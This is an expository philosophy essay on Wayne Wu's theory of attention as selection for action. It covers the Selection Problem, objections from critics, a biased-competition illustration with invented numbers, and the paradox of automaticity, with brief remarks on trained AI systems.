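# Selection for Action: Wayne Wu's Account of Intentional Agency, Consciousness and Learned AI Policies

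## What is the account, and what was it built to explain?

In the philosophy of action, an action is something an agent does, not something that merely happens in her body. Reaching for a glass is an action, but the reflexive kick when a doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap is not, even though its causes lie in the patient's own nerves and muscles. Wayne Wu, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, has been developing an account of that difference since 2011. Roughly, an agent faces many things she could respond to and many responses she could make, and she acts when one of those things comes to guide one of those responses. Her intention biases her toward one pairing over the others, and to attend to something is to take it up as a guide for her response. This description does not mention conscious experience. If the account is right, an agent may be able to act intentionally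 on something she does not experience, and perhaps without experiencing anything at all, so the account bears on AI systems that acquire their behavior by training.

The tap on the tendon can produce only one response, but the person at the table can respond to the sight of the glass in many ways. She can pick it up, push it away, point at it, or ignore it and reach for the book beside it. Wu relies a good deal on this contrast, including in his argument that a creature with no alternatives has only a pure reflex and so does not act.

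### The causal theory and what Wu thinks it leaves out

The standard view of how reaching for a glass differs from a reflex kick is the causal theory of action, on which an action is an event caused by the agent's mental states. A tap on the knee causes the kick, whereas the agent reaches because she wants a drink, believes the glass holds one and intends to take it. The central case is intentional action. On this theory, an agent does something intentionally if and only if her intention to do that very thing causes her behavior in the right way. The same movement can be intentional under one description and not under another. For example, she intentionally reaches for the glass, but she doesn't intend the exact angle through which her wrist turns as she does so.

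The phrase "in the right way" is meant to exclude cases where an intention brings about the intended result by accident. A nephew sets out to murder his uncle, drives too fast from nerves, and kills a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains, and Wu says in *Experts and Deviants* that there is no consensus on how to rule them out. He thinks this is a serious problem because the nephew lacks control over the killing, so a theory that cannot spell out "the right way" has not explained the control that intentional actions are supposed to exhibit.

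Wu argues that causal theorists overlooked attention. In nearly all their stock examples, the agent responds to something she perceives, such as a light switch to flick, a rope to let go of or a herd of pigs to scare. A person perceives far more than is relevant to what she is doing, so for perception to guide her movement, she has to respond to only some of it. Wu invites readers to look up "perception" and "attention" in the index of any classic discussion of action since Elizabeth Anscombe's 1957 work, and he expects them to find very little.

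Wu also wants the account to cover skill, where giving up some control can improve an action. A pianist drills a hard passage note by note until she can perform it with little thought. She has given up control over details she used to watch, and she plays better for it. The nephew's loss of control, by contrast, ruins his action. A theory of control should explain why losing control is a defect in his case and an achievement in hers, and it is hard to see how "her intention caused it" could do that on its own.

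None of this refutes the causal theory. Wu judges such theories to be at best incomplete and at worst inaccurate, but in *Experts and Deviants* he keeps the idea that an intentional action results from an intention, and tries to explain what has to lie between the intention and the action.

### The account in outline

*Attention as Selection for Action* (Wu, 2011) describes a person who can kick with either leg and has a football and a basketball in front of her. Four actions are open to her, but she can perform only one at a time, and unless she settles on one, she does nothing. Wu calls this the Many-Many Problem, and more recently the Selection Problem, of which the many-many case is the most familiar version. An *input* is a mental state that takes in a target, such as her seeing the football. A *response* is the bodily or mental change that the input can guide. The links between inputs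 and responses open to her at a time make up her *behavioral space*, and to act is to take one of those links. A *bias* is an internal factor that settles which link she takes by giving one possible action priority, and it explains why she performed that action. Her intention to kick the football with her left leg is a bias. When she kicks, the football's location, as she sees it, informs where her foot goes. Taking up the football to guide the kick in this way is *selection for action*, which Wu identifies with attention.

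The same structure applies to mental actions. To recall the capital of Germany, a person has to use one stored fact and ignore the facts she knows about France. To picture her mother's face, she has to draw on memories of her mother and not of her father.

In Wu's sense, an agent has selected the football if it guides her kick. No separate act of selection has to come first. In *Movements of Mind. Post 2*, a blog post on the second chapter of his 2023 book, Wu writes that if an agent has inputs, responses and the biases needed to settle between them, attention "comes for free" once she acts. Someone who dislikes the word "attention" for this role can therefore keep most of the theory of action and call the role something else, as Wu concedes in *Experts and Deviants*.

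### Whose selection, and does she experience it?

A machine that sorts gum balls by size selects without attending, and so does a single neuron that fires at one stimulus and not at another. To exclude such cases, Wu requires that the selecting belong to the subject. A state or process is *subject-level* if it belongs to the whole person or animal, and *subpersonal* if it belongs to a part or subsystem. For example, a person's seeing a glass is subject-level, while the activity in visual cortex that helps her see it is subpersonal.

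The reach for the glass is a problem for this view. Her intention has a content like *reach for that glass*, which does not specify how wide the glass is where her fingers will close. Yet something must register that width, or she will fumble. Perhaps a visual subsystem registers it and she does not. Wu replies with a reductio in the 2011 paper. If the subsystem selected the width without this constituting or sufficing for her selecting it, something other than her own perceiving would guide her grasp. That would contradict the ordinary assumption that she reaches in light of how she perceives things. So the subsystem's selection must constitute hers, or at least suffice for it.

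The argument brings out a real conflict, but it works only on someone who would rather keep the ordinary assumption. A critic could answer that people steer their reaches partly by information they do not, as whole persons, perceive, and that the ordinary assumption was only ever true of the coarse features. Carolyn Dicey Jennings, a philosopher at the University of California, Merced, raised a related worry in her review of Wu's first book. She thinks he treats "psychological" and "subject-level" as equivalent without arguing for it, when many researchers accept mental events that are subpersonal. She draws a comparison with a flock of starlings, in which one bird can change course without changing the flock's movement. Joshua Shepherd, reviewing the 2023 book, goes further and says that philosophical arguments should typically avoid the distinction between subject-level and subpersonal,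 since the sciences of working memory and cognitive control describe operations that fall on both sides of it. Wu cannot easily take that advice, because his account rules out the gum-ball machine by requiring that a subject do the selecting.

A subject-level state need not be conscious. A state is *phenomenally conscious* if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when someone tastes coffee. Wu says in the 2011 paper that the inputs and responses in a behavioral space need not be conscious, and that attention does not require phenomenal consciousness, though its most striking forms go with it. His main evidence there comes from blindsight, in which a person with brain damage responds to things in a part of the visual field where she reports seeing nothing.

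Wu takes his idea of attention from the psychologist William James, who in 1890 described it partly as "withdrawal from some things in order to deal effectively with others". In the same passage, James wrote that concentration of consciousness is essential to attention. Wu builds on the first part and sets the second aside, so he needs a separate argument that attention doesn't require consciousness.

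Wu is also more cautious about the facts than his theory requires. In the abstract of *The Case for Zombie Agency* (2013), listed on PhilPeople, he argues that action guided by unconscious representations does occur, but that the evidence at the time supported only a minimal amount of it.

### From 1987 to 2025

The central idea comes from the psychologists Alan Allport and Odmar Neumann, who published chapters in the 1987 volume *Perspectives on Perception and Action*. As Jennings describes their view, attention arises from the practical need to couple the processing of one target to the processing of one response when many couplings are possible. They opposed the view that attention arises from a general limit on how much the brain can process. Wu makes the point with the two balls. Even if the kicker had enough processing power to compute all four kicks at once, she would still have to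 settle on one, because she cannot kick both balls with both legs.

Jennings credits Wu with the claim that attention simply is selection for action, which neither psychologist had made. Wu reports that Allport, in correspondence, was inclined to resist the claim because people may attend to something in order to remember it, without planning any response. Wu answers that storing an item can itself be something a person does, in which case the items compete within a mental behavioral space like any others.

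In *Confronting Many-Many Problems* (2011), Wu argued that when perception guides an intentional bodily action, the perceiving is a necessary part of that action. He first stated the identity claim in full in *Attention as Selection for Action*, published the same year. His book *Attention* (2014) argued for the claim in stages, which Jennings sets out in her review. First, psychologists and neuroscientists already assume that if a subject selects something to perform an experimental task, she attends to it. Second, experimental tasks are not special, so the same holds for actions in general. Third, attention requires some kind of selection, and selection for action is a better candidate than selection for consciousness. Jennings found this last step weak because attention might be any selecting the subject does, whether or not it serves a particular purpose.

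*Movements of the Mind* (2023) extended the theory to reasoning, introspection and implicit bias. It also gave bias a much larger part, and intentions are only one kind of bias. In his review of the book, Henry Taylor picks out the case of a man who has resolved to be nice to someone but is still angry with her, and lashes out at an innocent remark. His anger links the remark to the outburst, against his intention. Wu's view of intention also changed. *Experts and Deviants* treated an intention as a standing state from which the action results. *Movements of the Mind. Post 1*, Wu's post on the book's first chapter, says that intentions are constituents of action that bias how the agent solves the problem, and are not causes of action at all. By then Wu had moved some distance from the causal theory he set out to repair.

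A revised edition of *Attention* appeared in 2025, as did *Attention as Selection for Action Defended*, a journal article answering critics. In a short commentary that November, *Mechanistic disunity as attention in crisis*, Wu (2025) wrote that attention "is not an explainer" but the thing to be explained. This seems slightly at odds with the complaint that action theorists cannot explain control because they left attention out. Most likely, the two are compatible because Wu never meant to add a mechanism to the causal theory. He uses "attention" to name the guiding that the theory took for granted, and psychology and neuroscience still have to explain how brains do it.

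### Strong theses and weaker ones

Wu holds two strong theses. The first is that every action involves solving a Selection Problem, and that this is metaphysically necessary, so no possible creature could act without solving one. The second is that attention is selection for action. Wu restated the first in *Action always involves attention* (2019), a reply to counterexamples from Jennings and Bence Nanay.

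Both have opponents. *Problems for Selection Problems* (2024), a commentary on the 2023 book, argues against the first that some intentional actions are causally necessitated, and that in those cases there were no causally possible alternatives to select among.

Wu now offers weaker claims to readers who doubt his stronger ones. In *Précis of Movements of the Mind* (2024), he suggests that the actions *of interest to theorists* arise from solving a Selection Problem, whether or not other actions do. He also offers two weaker claims about attention. The *Précis* says that attention is the subject's selecting a target for response, but only in the cases that theorists care about. *Attention as Selection for Action Defended* (2025) makes a conditional claim without that restriction, that if a subject selects something to guide her response, then she attends to it. Wu leaves open whether all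 attention is like that.

The conditional is nearly as useful as the identity for the question of consciousness. If selecting a target to guide a response is enough for attending to it, then anyone who selects a target she does not experience attends to it without experiencing it. This holds even if some other attention has nothing to do with action.

Limiting the claim about action to "actions of interest" is a more serious concession. These are the cases people already agree are actions, so the weaker claim can't be used to decide whether a creature or machine whose status is in doubt is acting. Deciding that requires a sufficient condition for acting with control, and Wu states one in *Experts and Deviants*. An agent exerts control in doing something if her doing it results from an intention to do it, and that intention solves her Many-Many Problem by directing the attention that couples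 input to response. Wu is more tentative about whether this condition is also necessary.

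## Does every action involve selection among possible responses?

Whether every action solves a Selection Problem depends on what else the agent could have done at the time. In the example of the kicker and two balls, the agent has so few options that we can list them all, which helps us judge the objections to Wu's claim.

### Building the behavioral space

Wu often talks as if the two balls were the kicker's inputs, but he explains in a footnote that this is only a convenient way to present the case, because an object creates possibilities for her only if she perceives it. A third ball that rolls up silently behind her adds nothing to what she can do. Her set of inputs is

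*I* = {seeing the football, seeing the basketball}

and her set of responses is

*R* = {kicking with the left leg, kicking with the right leg}.

Some bodily changes, such as goosebumps, don't belong in *R*. Wu includes a movement only if a state of the subject, such as perceiving or remembering something, can guide it. He also counts holding still, since a person can keep her body steady in light of what she sees. The example ignores that option, which is one reason he calls its behavioral space "restricted".

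Pairing each input with each response gives 2 × 2 = 4 links, and the kicker can manage all of them:

*L* = {(football, left), (football, right), (basketball, left), (basketball, right)}.

*L* is her behavioral space. In general, *n* inputs and *m* responses give at most *n* × *m* links. *L* has two members if her right leg is in a cast, and three if a post stands between her left leg and the basketball.

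Real behavioral spaces are far larger. The kicker can see each ball's color and texture as well as its location, though only the location matters to the kick. She also hears things and feels where her limbs are, and she has to use some of that information and ignore the rest. The set notation also doesn't specify how finely to divide the responses. "Kicking with the left leg" covers both hard and soft kicks, and counting them separately makes *L* larger.

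### Would unlimited capacity remove the problem?

Wu treats limits on cognition as only one kind of constraint on action, since extra processing power would not give the kicker extra legs. But suppose we remove the bodily limits too, by giving her four legs so that she can perform all four kicks at once. If she had to select only because she had too few legs, she no longer has to, and she can act without solving any problem. That would count against Wu's claim, which is about every possible agent.

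Wu can answer this objection with his later wording. In the *Précis*, he poses the Selection Problem as a question, "what is to be done?", and requires the agent to take *at least* one of her options. "All four" answers that question. As long as the four-legged kicker could have kicked only one ball, she has taken one course among several. If she could do nothing except all four kicks together, she has a single, complicated response, and Wu would have to class it with reflexes. His claim about every possible agent is therefore best read as a claim that agents have alternatives. Competition for the same leg only explains why people usually can't take all of their alternatives.

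Thinking makes this clearer because it doesn't depend on bodily movement. In Wu's example, someone deciding whether it is better to live in Europe or America has to draw on what she knows about quality of life and leave aside what she knows about quantum mechanics. A mind with unlimited capacity could perhaps call everything it knows to mind at once, but that would not answer the question. Similarly, someone who is asked for the capital of Germany and lists every fact she has ever learned has not recalled the capital in any useful sense. In these cases the task itself requires selection.

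Mental actions also fit the two-set picture a little less neatly. The kicker's seeing the ball and her leg's moving are separate events, but when someone pictures her mother's face, the input is a stored image and the response is her bringing that image to mind. Wu accepts that in such cases the response may just *be* the selection, perhaps in a changed form. This seems harmless, since she could still have brought other images to mind, but it means that "input" and "response" sometimes describe nearly the same thing.

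### Selection over time

Wu also considers a hypothetical creature that can process only one input at a time, so its set *I* has a single member at any instant. He thinks it can still be selective, because it can respond to some inputs and let others pass. Similarly, a person at a bus stop selects a bus when she lets three go by and boards the fourth, even if she never sees two at once.

The Selection Problem can arise at a single moment or across time, and counting the links open at one moment can miss the second version. Showing that a creature has no alternatives therefore requires looking at its behavior over time. A person at a bus stop who has let other buses pass faces only one bus at 9:05, but what she does then depends on her having been able to let that one pass too.

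### The argument from pure reflex

These examples show that people routinely face Selection Problems. They don't show that every possible agent must. For that, Wu relies on the contrast between actions and reflexes. In his post on the first chapter of *Movements of the Mind*, Wu describes the argument as deductive and says that the contrast entails the conclusion. One way to set out the steps is this:

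1. A pure reflex is a response that its stimulus fixes, with no alternative link available.
2. No pure reflex is an action.
3. If a creature has only one link available, its response is a pure reflex.
4. So a creature that acts has at least two links available.
5. If a creature has at least two links available, then to do anything it must take some link, and in doing so it solves a Selection Problem.
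6. So every action solves a Selection Problem.

The argument is valid, and step 2 is hard to deny if the model is the kick at the doctor's. Step 3 is much less secure. The definition in step 1 requires that the stimulus fix the response and that no other response be available, but a creature might meet the second condition without meeting the first. For example, an animal might be able to perceive only food and make only one movement, closing its mouth. It closes its mouth on the food when it is hungry and does nothing when it isn't. The animal has a single link, but the food alone doesn't fix its response, because the response also depends on what the animal wants.

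Wu could change the definition so that having no alternative link is enough to make a response a pure reflex. Step 3 would then be true by definition, but step 2 would need a new defense. The knee jerk is the example that convinces people that reflexes aren't actions, but it differs from a reach in two ways. The patient has no alternative response to the tap, and nothing she wants or intends explains the kick. A causal theorist will say that only the second difference matters. If so, the hungry animal might be acting, in a very simple way, even though it can do only one thing. Comparing a reach with a knee jerk can't settle which difference matters, because the two cases differ in both ways.

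In *Problems for Selection Problems*, Antonia Peacocke, a philosopher at Stanford University, rejects the argument. She thinks the contrast with reflex shows neither that action must solve a Selection Problem nor that reflex doesn't solve one. Physiology gives some support to her second point. An animal can have one reflex that pulls a leg away from something painful and another that scratches an itch with the same leg. If both stimuli arrive together, the leg can't do both. This looks a lot like a Selection Problem, because there are two links from stimulus to response, the animal's body takes one, and something inside the animal explains which.

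Wu can reply that the inputs to these reflexes belong to the animal's spinal cord and not to the animal, so they are not inputs in his sense. That seems right on his definitions. But then the requirement that the subject do the selecting, rather than the absence of alternatives, keeps the two reflexes from being actions. Wu would need to defend that requirement separately.

Some responses may also be neither actions nor reflexes. In *Action, Reaction, and Reflex*, the philosopher Colin McGinn argues that reactions form a category that fits neither description well. Someone who throws up her hands at a loud bang might be an example. Wu's definition classifies her response as an action or a reflex depending on whether she had another response available. If she did, he seems committed to saying that she acted, since he counts selecting a path through behavioral space as action. Some readers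 will find this too broad a definition of action, though Wu can add that she did not act *intentionally*.

### Counterexamples from Jennings and Nanay

In 2016, Jennings and Nanay offered counterexamples in which agents supposedly acted without facing a Many-Many Problem. In *Action always involves attention*, Wu replied that they had misunderstood what he meant by a pure reflex, and offered a simplified version of his argument.

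The reply is substantive because the notion of a pure reflex is much narrower than the ordinary notion of a reflex. People can often hold back a cough or delay a blink. If the person could have done something other than cough, the cough isn't a pure reflex, however automatic it feels. An action that is quick, unreflective and nearly impossible to resist therefore doesn't refute Wu unless the agent had no other link from input to response available.

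Such cases are hard to construct with human beings. Take a patient who can move only one finger and has only one button within reach. She presses it to call a nurse. She has one target and apparently one thing to do with it, but she could also have held her finger still. Holding still counts as a response on Wu's view if what she perceives can guide it, so there are two links in her space:

*L* = {(button, press), (button, hold still)}.

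This is a Selection Problem with one input and two responses, so it is consistent with Wu's more general claim about Selection Problems. It is not a Many-Many Problem, at least at that moment, so it will look like a counterexample to anyone who takes the original name literally. If pressing now and pressing a minute later count as different responses, the patient has more than two options.

Habitual actions can also involve selection, even when practice has made one response so dominant that the others seem unavailable. A person who has turned left at the same corner every morning for ten years may turn left on the day she meant to turn right. Practice strongly biased her toward turning left, but she could still have turned right, and with a bit more care she would have. In *Attention as Selection for Action Defended*, Wu makes a similar point about the attention involved in habits. He suggests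 that the selection has become automatic, which is compatible with its still taking place.

Wu answers human counterexamples better than those involving invented creatures. The hungry animal that can only close its mouth can't hold still in response to what it perceives. When it isn't hungry, its mouth doesn't move, but nothing guides it to stay still. Wu has to say that this animal never acts, even when it closes its mouth because it wants food. People's intuitions about such an animal are probably too weak to refute him, but they don't support him either. He claims that no possible creature acts without alternatives, and the pure reflex argument establishes this only for readers who already agree with him about the animal.

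### What makes an alternative available?

Peacocke's first objection, that some intentional actions are causally necessitated and so leave the agent nothing to select among, does not need invented animals. Its force depends on what it means for a link to be available. The 2011 paper defines a link as a possible causal connection between an input and a response at a time, which can be understood in at least two ways. On a strict reading, we hold fixed everything about the world at that moment, including the kicker's intention, and ask whether the laws of nature would allow her to take a different link. On a looser reading, we ask what she has the capacity to do. She can see the basketball and has a working right leg, so the sight of the basketball could guide a right-footed kick if she were inclined differently.

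On the strict reading, Peacocke's objection is very strong. If determinism is true, everything anyone does is necessitated, and Wu would have to conclude that nobody has ever acted.

There is good reason to think Wu needs the looser reading anyway. Intentions are supposed to *solve* Selection Problems by biasing the agent toward one link. Suppose the kicker's intention to kick the football with her left leg is so firm that she is certain to do it. On the strict reading, her intention has removed the other three links from *L*, so there was no problem for it to solve. A half-hearted intention would leave the problem in place. She would therefore act when she is wavering but not when she is resolved, which can't be what Wu means. He also says in a footnote that the behavioral space as a whole amounts to a complex disposition for action, and a disposition can exist without being manifested,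 as when a soluble sugar cube stays dry.

The looser reading also handles harder cases, such as the kind the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described in 1969. In a version adapted to the kicker, a neuroscientist has put a device in her brain that will force her to kick the football with her left leg if she shows any sign of doing something else. She kicks it with her left leg for her own reasons, so the device never switches on. She could not have done otherwise, yet she clearly acted. Wu can say that she still had the capacity for the other three kicks, and that the device would only have stopped her from using it, much as a raincoat over the sugar cube would stop it from dissolving without making it less soluble.

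Another way to avoid the objection would be to count only the alternatives that the agent considers. In *Action as Selection*, McGinn describes a man who wonders what to have for dinner, reviews the possibilities and picks one. He can review several dinners even if it was settled all along which one he would pick. But requiring the agent to consider alternatives makes selection much more demanding than Wu wants. The kicker may never have thought about using her right leg, and Wu means his account to cover the many things people do without reviewing any options.

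The looser reading is vague. If the kicker's alternatives are whatever she could do if she were inclined differently, we need to specify how different her inclinations may be. A person with a severe spider phobia is physically able to pick up a spider, but it is less clear whether doing so belongs in her behavioral space under ordinary circumstances. The same question arises for a trained neural network, which might be only a very complicated reflex.

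Wu's weaker thesis doesn't answer Peacocke's first objection by itself. In his post on the first chapter, Wu limits the claim to "most actions of philosophical concern", in fields such as ethics and epistemology. This limit would help if necessitated actions were rare or uninteresting, but if determinism is true, they include every promise kept and every conclusion drawn, which are the actions philosophers care about. The weaker thesis avoids the objection only if Wu also adopts the looser reading of "available". The thesis is then plausible, because nearly everyone whose actions interest an ethicist had the capacity to do something else.

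### Does solving one problem require solving another?

Peacocke's second objection is that Wu's view leads to a regress. On the picture she attributes to him, forming an intention solves one selection problem, and acting on it requires solving more. Someone who intends to have a drink still has to settle which glass to reach for, which hand to use and how wide to open her fingers. If settling each of these required a further action, and that action had to solve its own selection problem, she would never move her hand. Peacocke thinks the regress threatens the possibility of action in general.

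In *Attention as Selection for Action: A Challenge*, Aaron Henry reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that action would be impossible whether attending is an action or a reflex. If it is an action, it poses a selection problem that only further attention can solve, and so on forever. If it is a reflex, the agent has no role in her own action.

Both arguments rely heavily on the idea that an agent has to solve a Selection Problem *before* she acts. For Wu, though, attention is part of the action and "not an extra ingredient". An agent who reaches for a glass settles which hand she uses, how far her wrist turns and how fast she moves in the course of reaching. Likewise, a person who walks across a room settles her route and the length of her stride by walking, without needing a separate action for each. An action can solve many problems at once, even if the agent didn't have to solve any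 of them first.

Wu's treatment of automatic features also helps here. In the *Précis*, Wu describes someone who intentionally imagines a pink elephant. The elephant may face left, though she never intended it to face in any particular direction. Something in her settled the direction, but she didn't have to perform a further action of choosing it. The elephant's facing left is a feature of her intentional imagining and could have been otherwise, so it is neither a separate action nor a pure reflex, as Henry's two options would require.

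A regress could also start earlier, when the agent forms the intention. If forming an intention is itself an action, some bias must explain why she formed this intention and not another. The regress would be endless if that bias always had to be an earlier intention, but Wu allows many biases that aren't intentions, so it can end in thirst, anger or habit. An agent's choices then go back to things she didn't choose, which may seem unsatisfying, but most theories of action have to accept that.

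These replies stop the regress but don't fully answer Henry's second worry. Wu remarks that when a person reaches for a glass, her motor system "takes control" of details such as the rotation of her wrist. This raises the question of how much of the selecting *she* does. The natural answer is that her intention governs what her motor system does, but the strength of that answer depends on how well Wu explains how intentions do this.

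Retreating to the weak thesis does not avoid the regress. If Peacocke were right, nobody could perform even an ordinary action such as reaching for a glass. The *Précis*, which Wu wrote for the same symposium as Peacocke's commentary, doesn't discuss the regress. The weak thesis survives only if solving a Selection Problem is part of acting rather than a task that comes before it.

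## How does an intention settle which action happens?

When an agent takes one link out of several, we have to cite a bias to explain why she took that one. An intention is only one bias among many, so an account of intentional action has to describe what an intention does and what happens when another bias opposes it.

### Bias and the intelligibility constraint

Wu defines a bias as internal to the agent, so a shove from behind isn't one, even if it settles where she goes. A bias only gives an action priority, so a stronger bias can override it.

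Several biases can operate at once. In the *Précis*, Wu describes a moderator who looks around the room after an academic talk and lists the people with questions. Moderators tend to favor faculty over students, so some departments have a rule that students ask the first few questions. A moderator who follows the rule intends to look for students, and this intention works against a bias she may not know she has. "Bias" is a neutral term here, and it also covers the training that draws a radiologist's eye to the right part of a scan.

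The definition is so broad that calling an intention a bias explains little about how it works. Wu's 2011 paper adds the *intelligibility constraint*, which requires that in intentional action the agent's selections be consistent with what she intends and help her achieve it. In *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity*, Wu gives the example of a mathematics student who needs an axiom of set theory during an exam. She has to recall that axiom out of all the mathematics she knows, and then do something with it. She could use it in her proof, plan how to format it for a journal article, or put it in a catchy jingle. If she found herself composing the jingle, she would regard this as involuntary.

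On Wu's account, her selections have to fit her intention because she has that intention, not by luck. She has to recall the right axiom *because* she intends to solve the problem, and not only because the student in front of her is humming a song about sets. Her selections also have to fit together. A driver on a narrow street, for example, has to steer in light of where the parked cars are. Seeing the cars would not help her if she steered by the trees behind them.

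Matthew Fulkerson, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, thinks this picture is incomplete. In *Motivation and Movements of the Mind* (2024), he argues that we cannot fully understand attention and bias without the role of motivation in driving behavior. In the exam example, the student's intention represents solving the problem, but that alone doesn't explain why she is still working an hour later when she would rather leave. In *The Will*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers describes intentions as "cold", meaning that they involve no feeling, although they tend to persist and resist temptation to some degree. If he is right, Wu needs to explain where an intention gets its strength. Wu's definition allows desires and emotions as further biases, so he could add motivation to his account without giving up any of it.

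### Slips of action

A driver normally turns right at a certain traffic light to go home. Today she has decided to buy milk, which means turning left, but she turns right anyway. Wu also cites William James's case of someone who goes upstairs to dress for dinner and inadvertently gets into bed.

Slips seem to pose a problem for Wu because people say the driver slipped through inattention, while his account implies that she was attending to something. She took one link among several, and so solved a Selection Problem. Wu replies that she was inattentive in failing to make the selections that her plan to buy milk required, but she attended to the road home, which guided her steering. He calls this a defective form of attention because it goes against her intention, and he suggests that habit or some malfunction causes it.

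The intelligibility constraint therefore applies to intentional action, not to selection in general. An agent can make selections that defeat her plan. When she does, a bias such as habit explains her action. Even in a slip, her intentions may govern much of her behavior. The driver intentionally stopped at the light and stayed in her lane. Her intention to buy milk failed only to determine which way she turned.

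These cases are anecdotes, so they don't establish how often habit overrides intention or what determines which one prevails. They do show that Wu's account needs competing biases, with intention as one of them.

### How a brain might implement bias

Robert Desimone and John Duncan set out a neuroscientific model of this kind, called *biased competition*, in 1995. Wu links his account to it only briefly, as Taylor points out in his review. In the model, neural mechanisms that carry different information compete for further processing because the brain's capacity is limited. A mechanism gains an advantage when its information is relevant to the task. When the kicker looks at the two balls, her intention would strengthen her brain's response to the football and weaken its response to the basketball.

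*Divisive normalization* is a calculation that can make this competition precise. To find the response to one input, we divide that input's strength by the total strength of all the inputs plus a constant. A bias enters as a weight that multiplies an input's strength. With two inputs of strengths *s*₁ and *s*₂, weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, and a constant *c*, the response to the first is

*r*₁ = *w*₁*s*₁ / (*c* + *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂).

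The following illustration uses invented numbers, with *c* = 2. The two balls start with equal strengths of 10 and weights of 1.

| Situation | Response to football | Response to basketball |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 10/22 ≈ 0.45 | 10/22 ≈ 0.45 |
| Intention triples the football's weight | 30/42 ≈ 0.71 | 10/42 ≈ 0.24 |
| Same intention, but the basketball has strength 40 | 30/72 ≈ 0.42 | 40/72 ≈ 0.56 |

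When the intention triples the football's weight, the response to the basketball falls by almost half, even though the basketball itself hasn't changed, because we divide both responses by a total that includes the football's weighted strength. The brain could therefore favor one ball and hold back the other without a separate process for ignoring things. The last row resembles a slip, because the intention gives the football the same extra weight, but the basketball is so conspicuous that it still gets the larger response. A habit could have the same effect by adding a weight of its own.

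Wu suggested something similar in a 2011 footnote, where he compared having an intention to setting the weights of a neural network. But the calculation covers only part of what his account needs. It produces two responses of different sizes, and some further process has to turn that difference into a single kick. It also covers only the inputs, while Wu thinks that an intention biases responses too. Favoring the football doesn't settle which leg the kicker uses. Finally, the equation doesn't include the reason the weight is high. A brain injury could also triple a weight, but the weight implements the kicker's intention only if it is high because she intends to kick the football.

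The biased competition model also starts from limited processing capacity, whereas Wu denies that such limits are why selection is necessary. The two views are compatible if the model describes how limited human brains solve a problem that an unlimited brain would also face. In that case, evidence for biased competition in human brains supports Wu's account of how people select, but not his claim that every possible agent must select.

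### Part of the action or its cause?

Wu's later view that an intention is a constituent of the action rather than its cause seems to conflict with his earlier work. In *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity*, for instance, he writes of the causal influence of intention on selection.

The two views are easier to reconcile than they look. According to *Movements of the Mind*, an intentional action has three constituents: the agent's intending, her taking in a target, and her response. The intention biases the other two, and the target as she takes it in guides the response. So the intention affects the other parts of the action but doesn't cause the action as a whole, because it is itself one of the parts.

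Wu puts the intention inside the action because he thinks that theories which identify actions by their causes make the agent something under control rather than something *in* control. If the kicker's intention set off a kick that then unfolded by itself, her part would be over before the action began. Wu argues that for her to control the kick while it happens, the states through which she controls it must be part of the kick.

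A causal theorist can object that the intention is the kicker's own, so if it controls her kick, arguably she does too. A cause can also keep working after its effect has begun, as a flame keeps water boiling. An intention that lasted through the kick and kept correcting it would give her continuing control even if it counted as a cause outside the action. Most of the benefit seems to come from the intention lasting through the action, and less from calling it a constituent of the action.

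That continuing role does help with the case of the nephew who accidentally runs over his uncle. His intention to kill his uncle explains why he was driving and why he was nervous, but he did not use the sight of his uncle to steer toward him. The book treats central cases of deviance as disruptions of attention that leave the agent without the right sort of guidance. A causal theorist could adopt this explanation if she also gave attention a role.

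### The paradox of automaticity

An intention that lasts through an action still represents only a little of it. Wu thinks that this ordinary fact leads to a paradox, which consists of three claims:

1. An agent who acts intentionally exercises control.
2. Much about her intentional actions is automatic.
3. Whatever is automatic is not controlled.

Reaching for a glass supports the first two claims, since the agent controls which glass she reaches for while her motor system sets the speed of the reach and the turn of her wrist. The third comes from psychologists, who commonly divide mental processes into controlled and automatic ones. If the third claim is true as psychologists usually understand it, the first two can't both be true.

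In *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity*, Wu argues that the problem threatens to eliminate action altogether. He starts from the philosopher Galen Strawson's view that very little of our thinking is action. On this view, someone who wants to imagine a pink elephant can specify what she wants, but then has to wait for the image to appear. Strawson compares the image's arrival to a dart's entering the board, which isn't a further action after the throw. Wu points out that the same reasoning applies to bodily movement. A reach's trajectory, speed and grip force make it the particular reach it is, and the agent's motor system produces all of these automatically. If automaticity excludes control, it is hard to say what the agent still controls.

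Psychologists once accepted the third claim in a simple form. In 1977, Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin defined an automatic process as one that runs without the subject's active control or attention. Psychologists later found that many supposedly automatic processes do depend on how people direct their attention. Because they still equated control with directing attention, they stopped defining automaticity as the absence of control and listed its typical features instead. One encyclopedia entry lists 13 contrasts between automatic and controlled processes. Wu keeps the definition of automaticity as the absence of control but drops the idea that control and attention are the same thing, so on his account attention can itself be automatic.

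Wu solves this by applying "controlled" and "automatic" to features of an action instead of to whole processes. A feature is controlled at a time if the action has it because the agent intends to act in that way, and otherwise it is automatic. The same feature can't be both at once, so the third claim is true. But one action can have features of both kinds, so the first two claims are also true. Someone who imagines a pink elephant because she intends to has therefore acted, even if the direction the elephant faces is automatic. Wu calls an agent *passive* when every feature of her behavior is automatic, in which case she isn't acting intentionally.

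Another solution would be to assign control and automaticity to different processes within the same act. Dennis Polis proposed this in a comment on Wu's post about the first chapter of *Movements of the Mind*, using the example of a marathon runner whose commitment to keep going is intentional while her leg movements are automatic. Wu replied that control and automaticity belong to different features of one action. Both descriptions fit the run, so the example gives no reason to prefer either.

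Wu's solution removes the contradiction, but his definition oddly groups the driver's wrong turn with her wrist movement, since she intended neither. The wrist movement helps her carry out her plan, while the wrong turn ruins it. Wu needs the intelligibility constraint to distinguish harmless automaticity from a failure of control.

The definition also implies that a beginner at the piano controls more than an expert does, since only the beginner intends each note. Wu answers with his piano teacher's remark that one practices to be able to play a piece however one wants. That is a sensible point about skill, but it concerns the many ways the expert *could* play, whereas the definition concerns what she intends now. The pianist example supports Shepherd's suspicion, in his review of *Movements of the Mind*, that control and automaticity have several dimensions and that a single technical definition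 may not be the best way to study them.

The word "because" in the definition raises a further difficulty, since the nephew killed his uncle because he intended to but didn't control the killing. In the *Précis*, Wu says that his definition is subject to the usual caveats about how actions are caused, so he can't use it to explain what it is for an intention to bring something about in the right way. He has to explain that with his account of guidance.

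### Intention as memory

An agent's control depends on what she intends, so it changes whenever her intention does. Wu studies these changes by treating an intention as a kind of memory, which he calls practical memory or memory for work.

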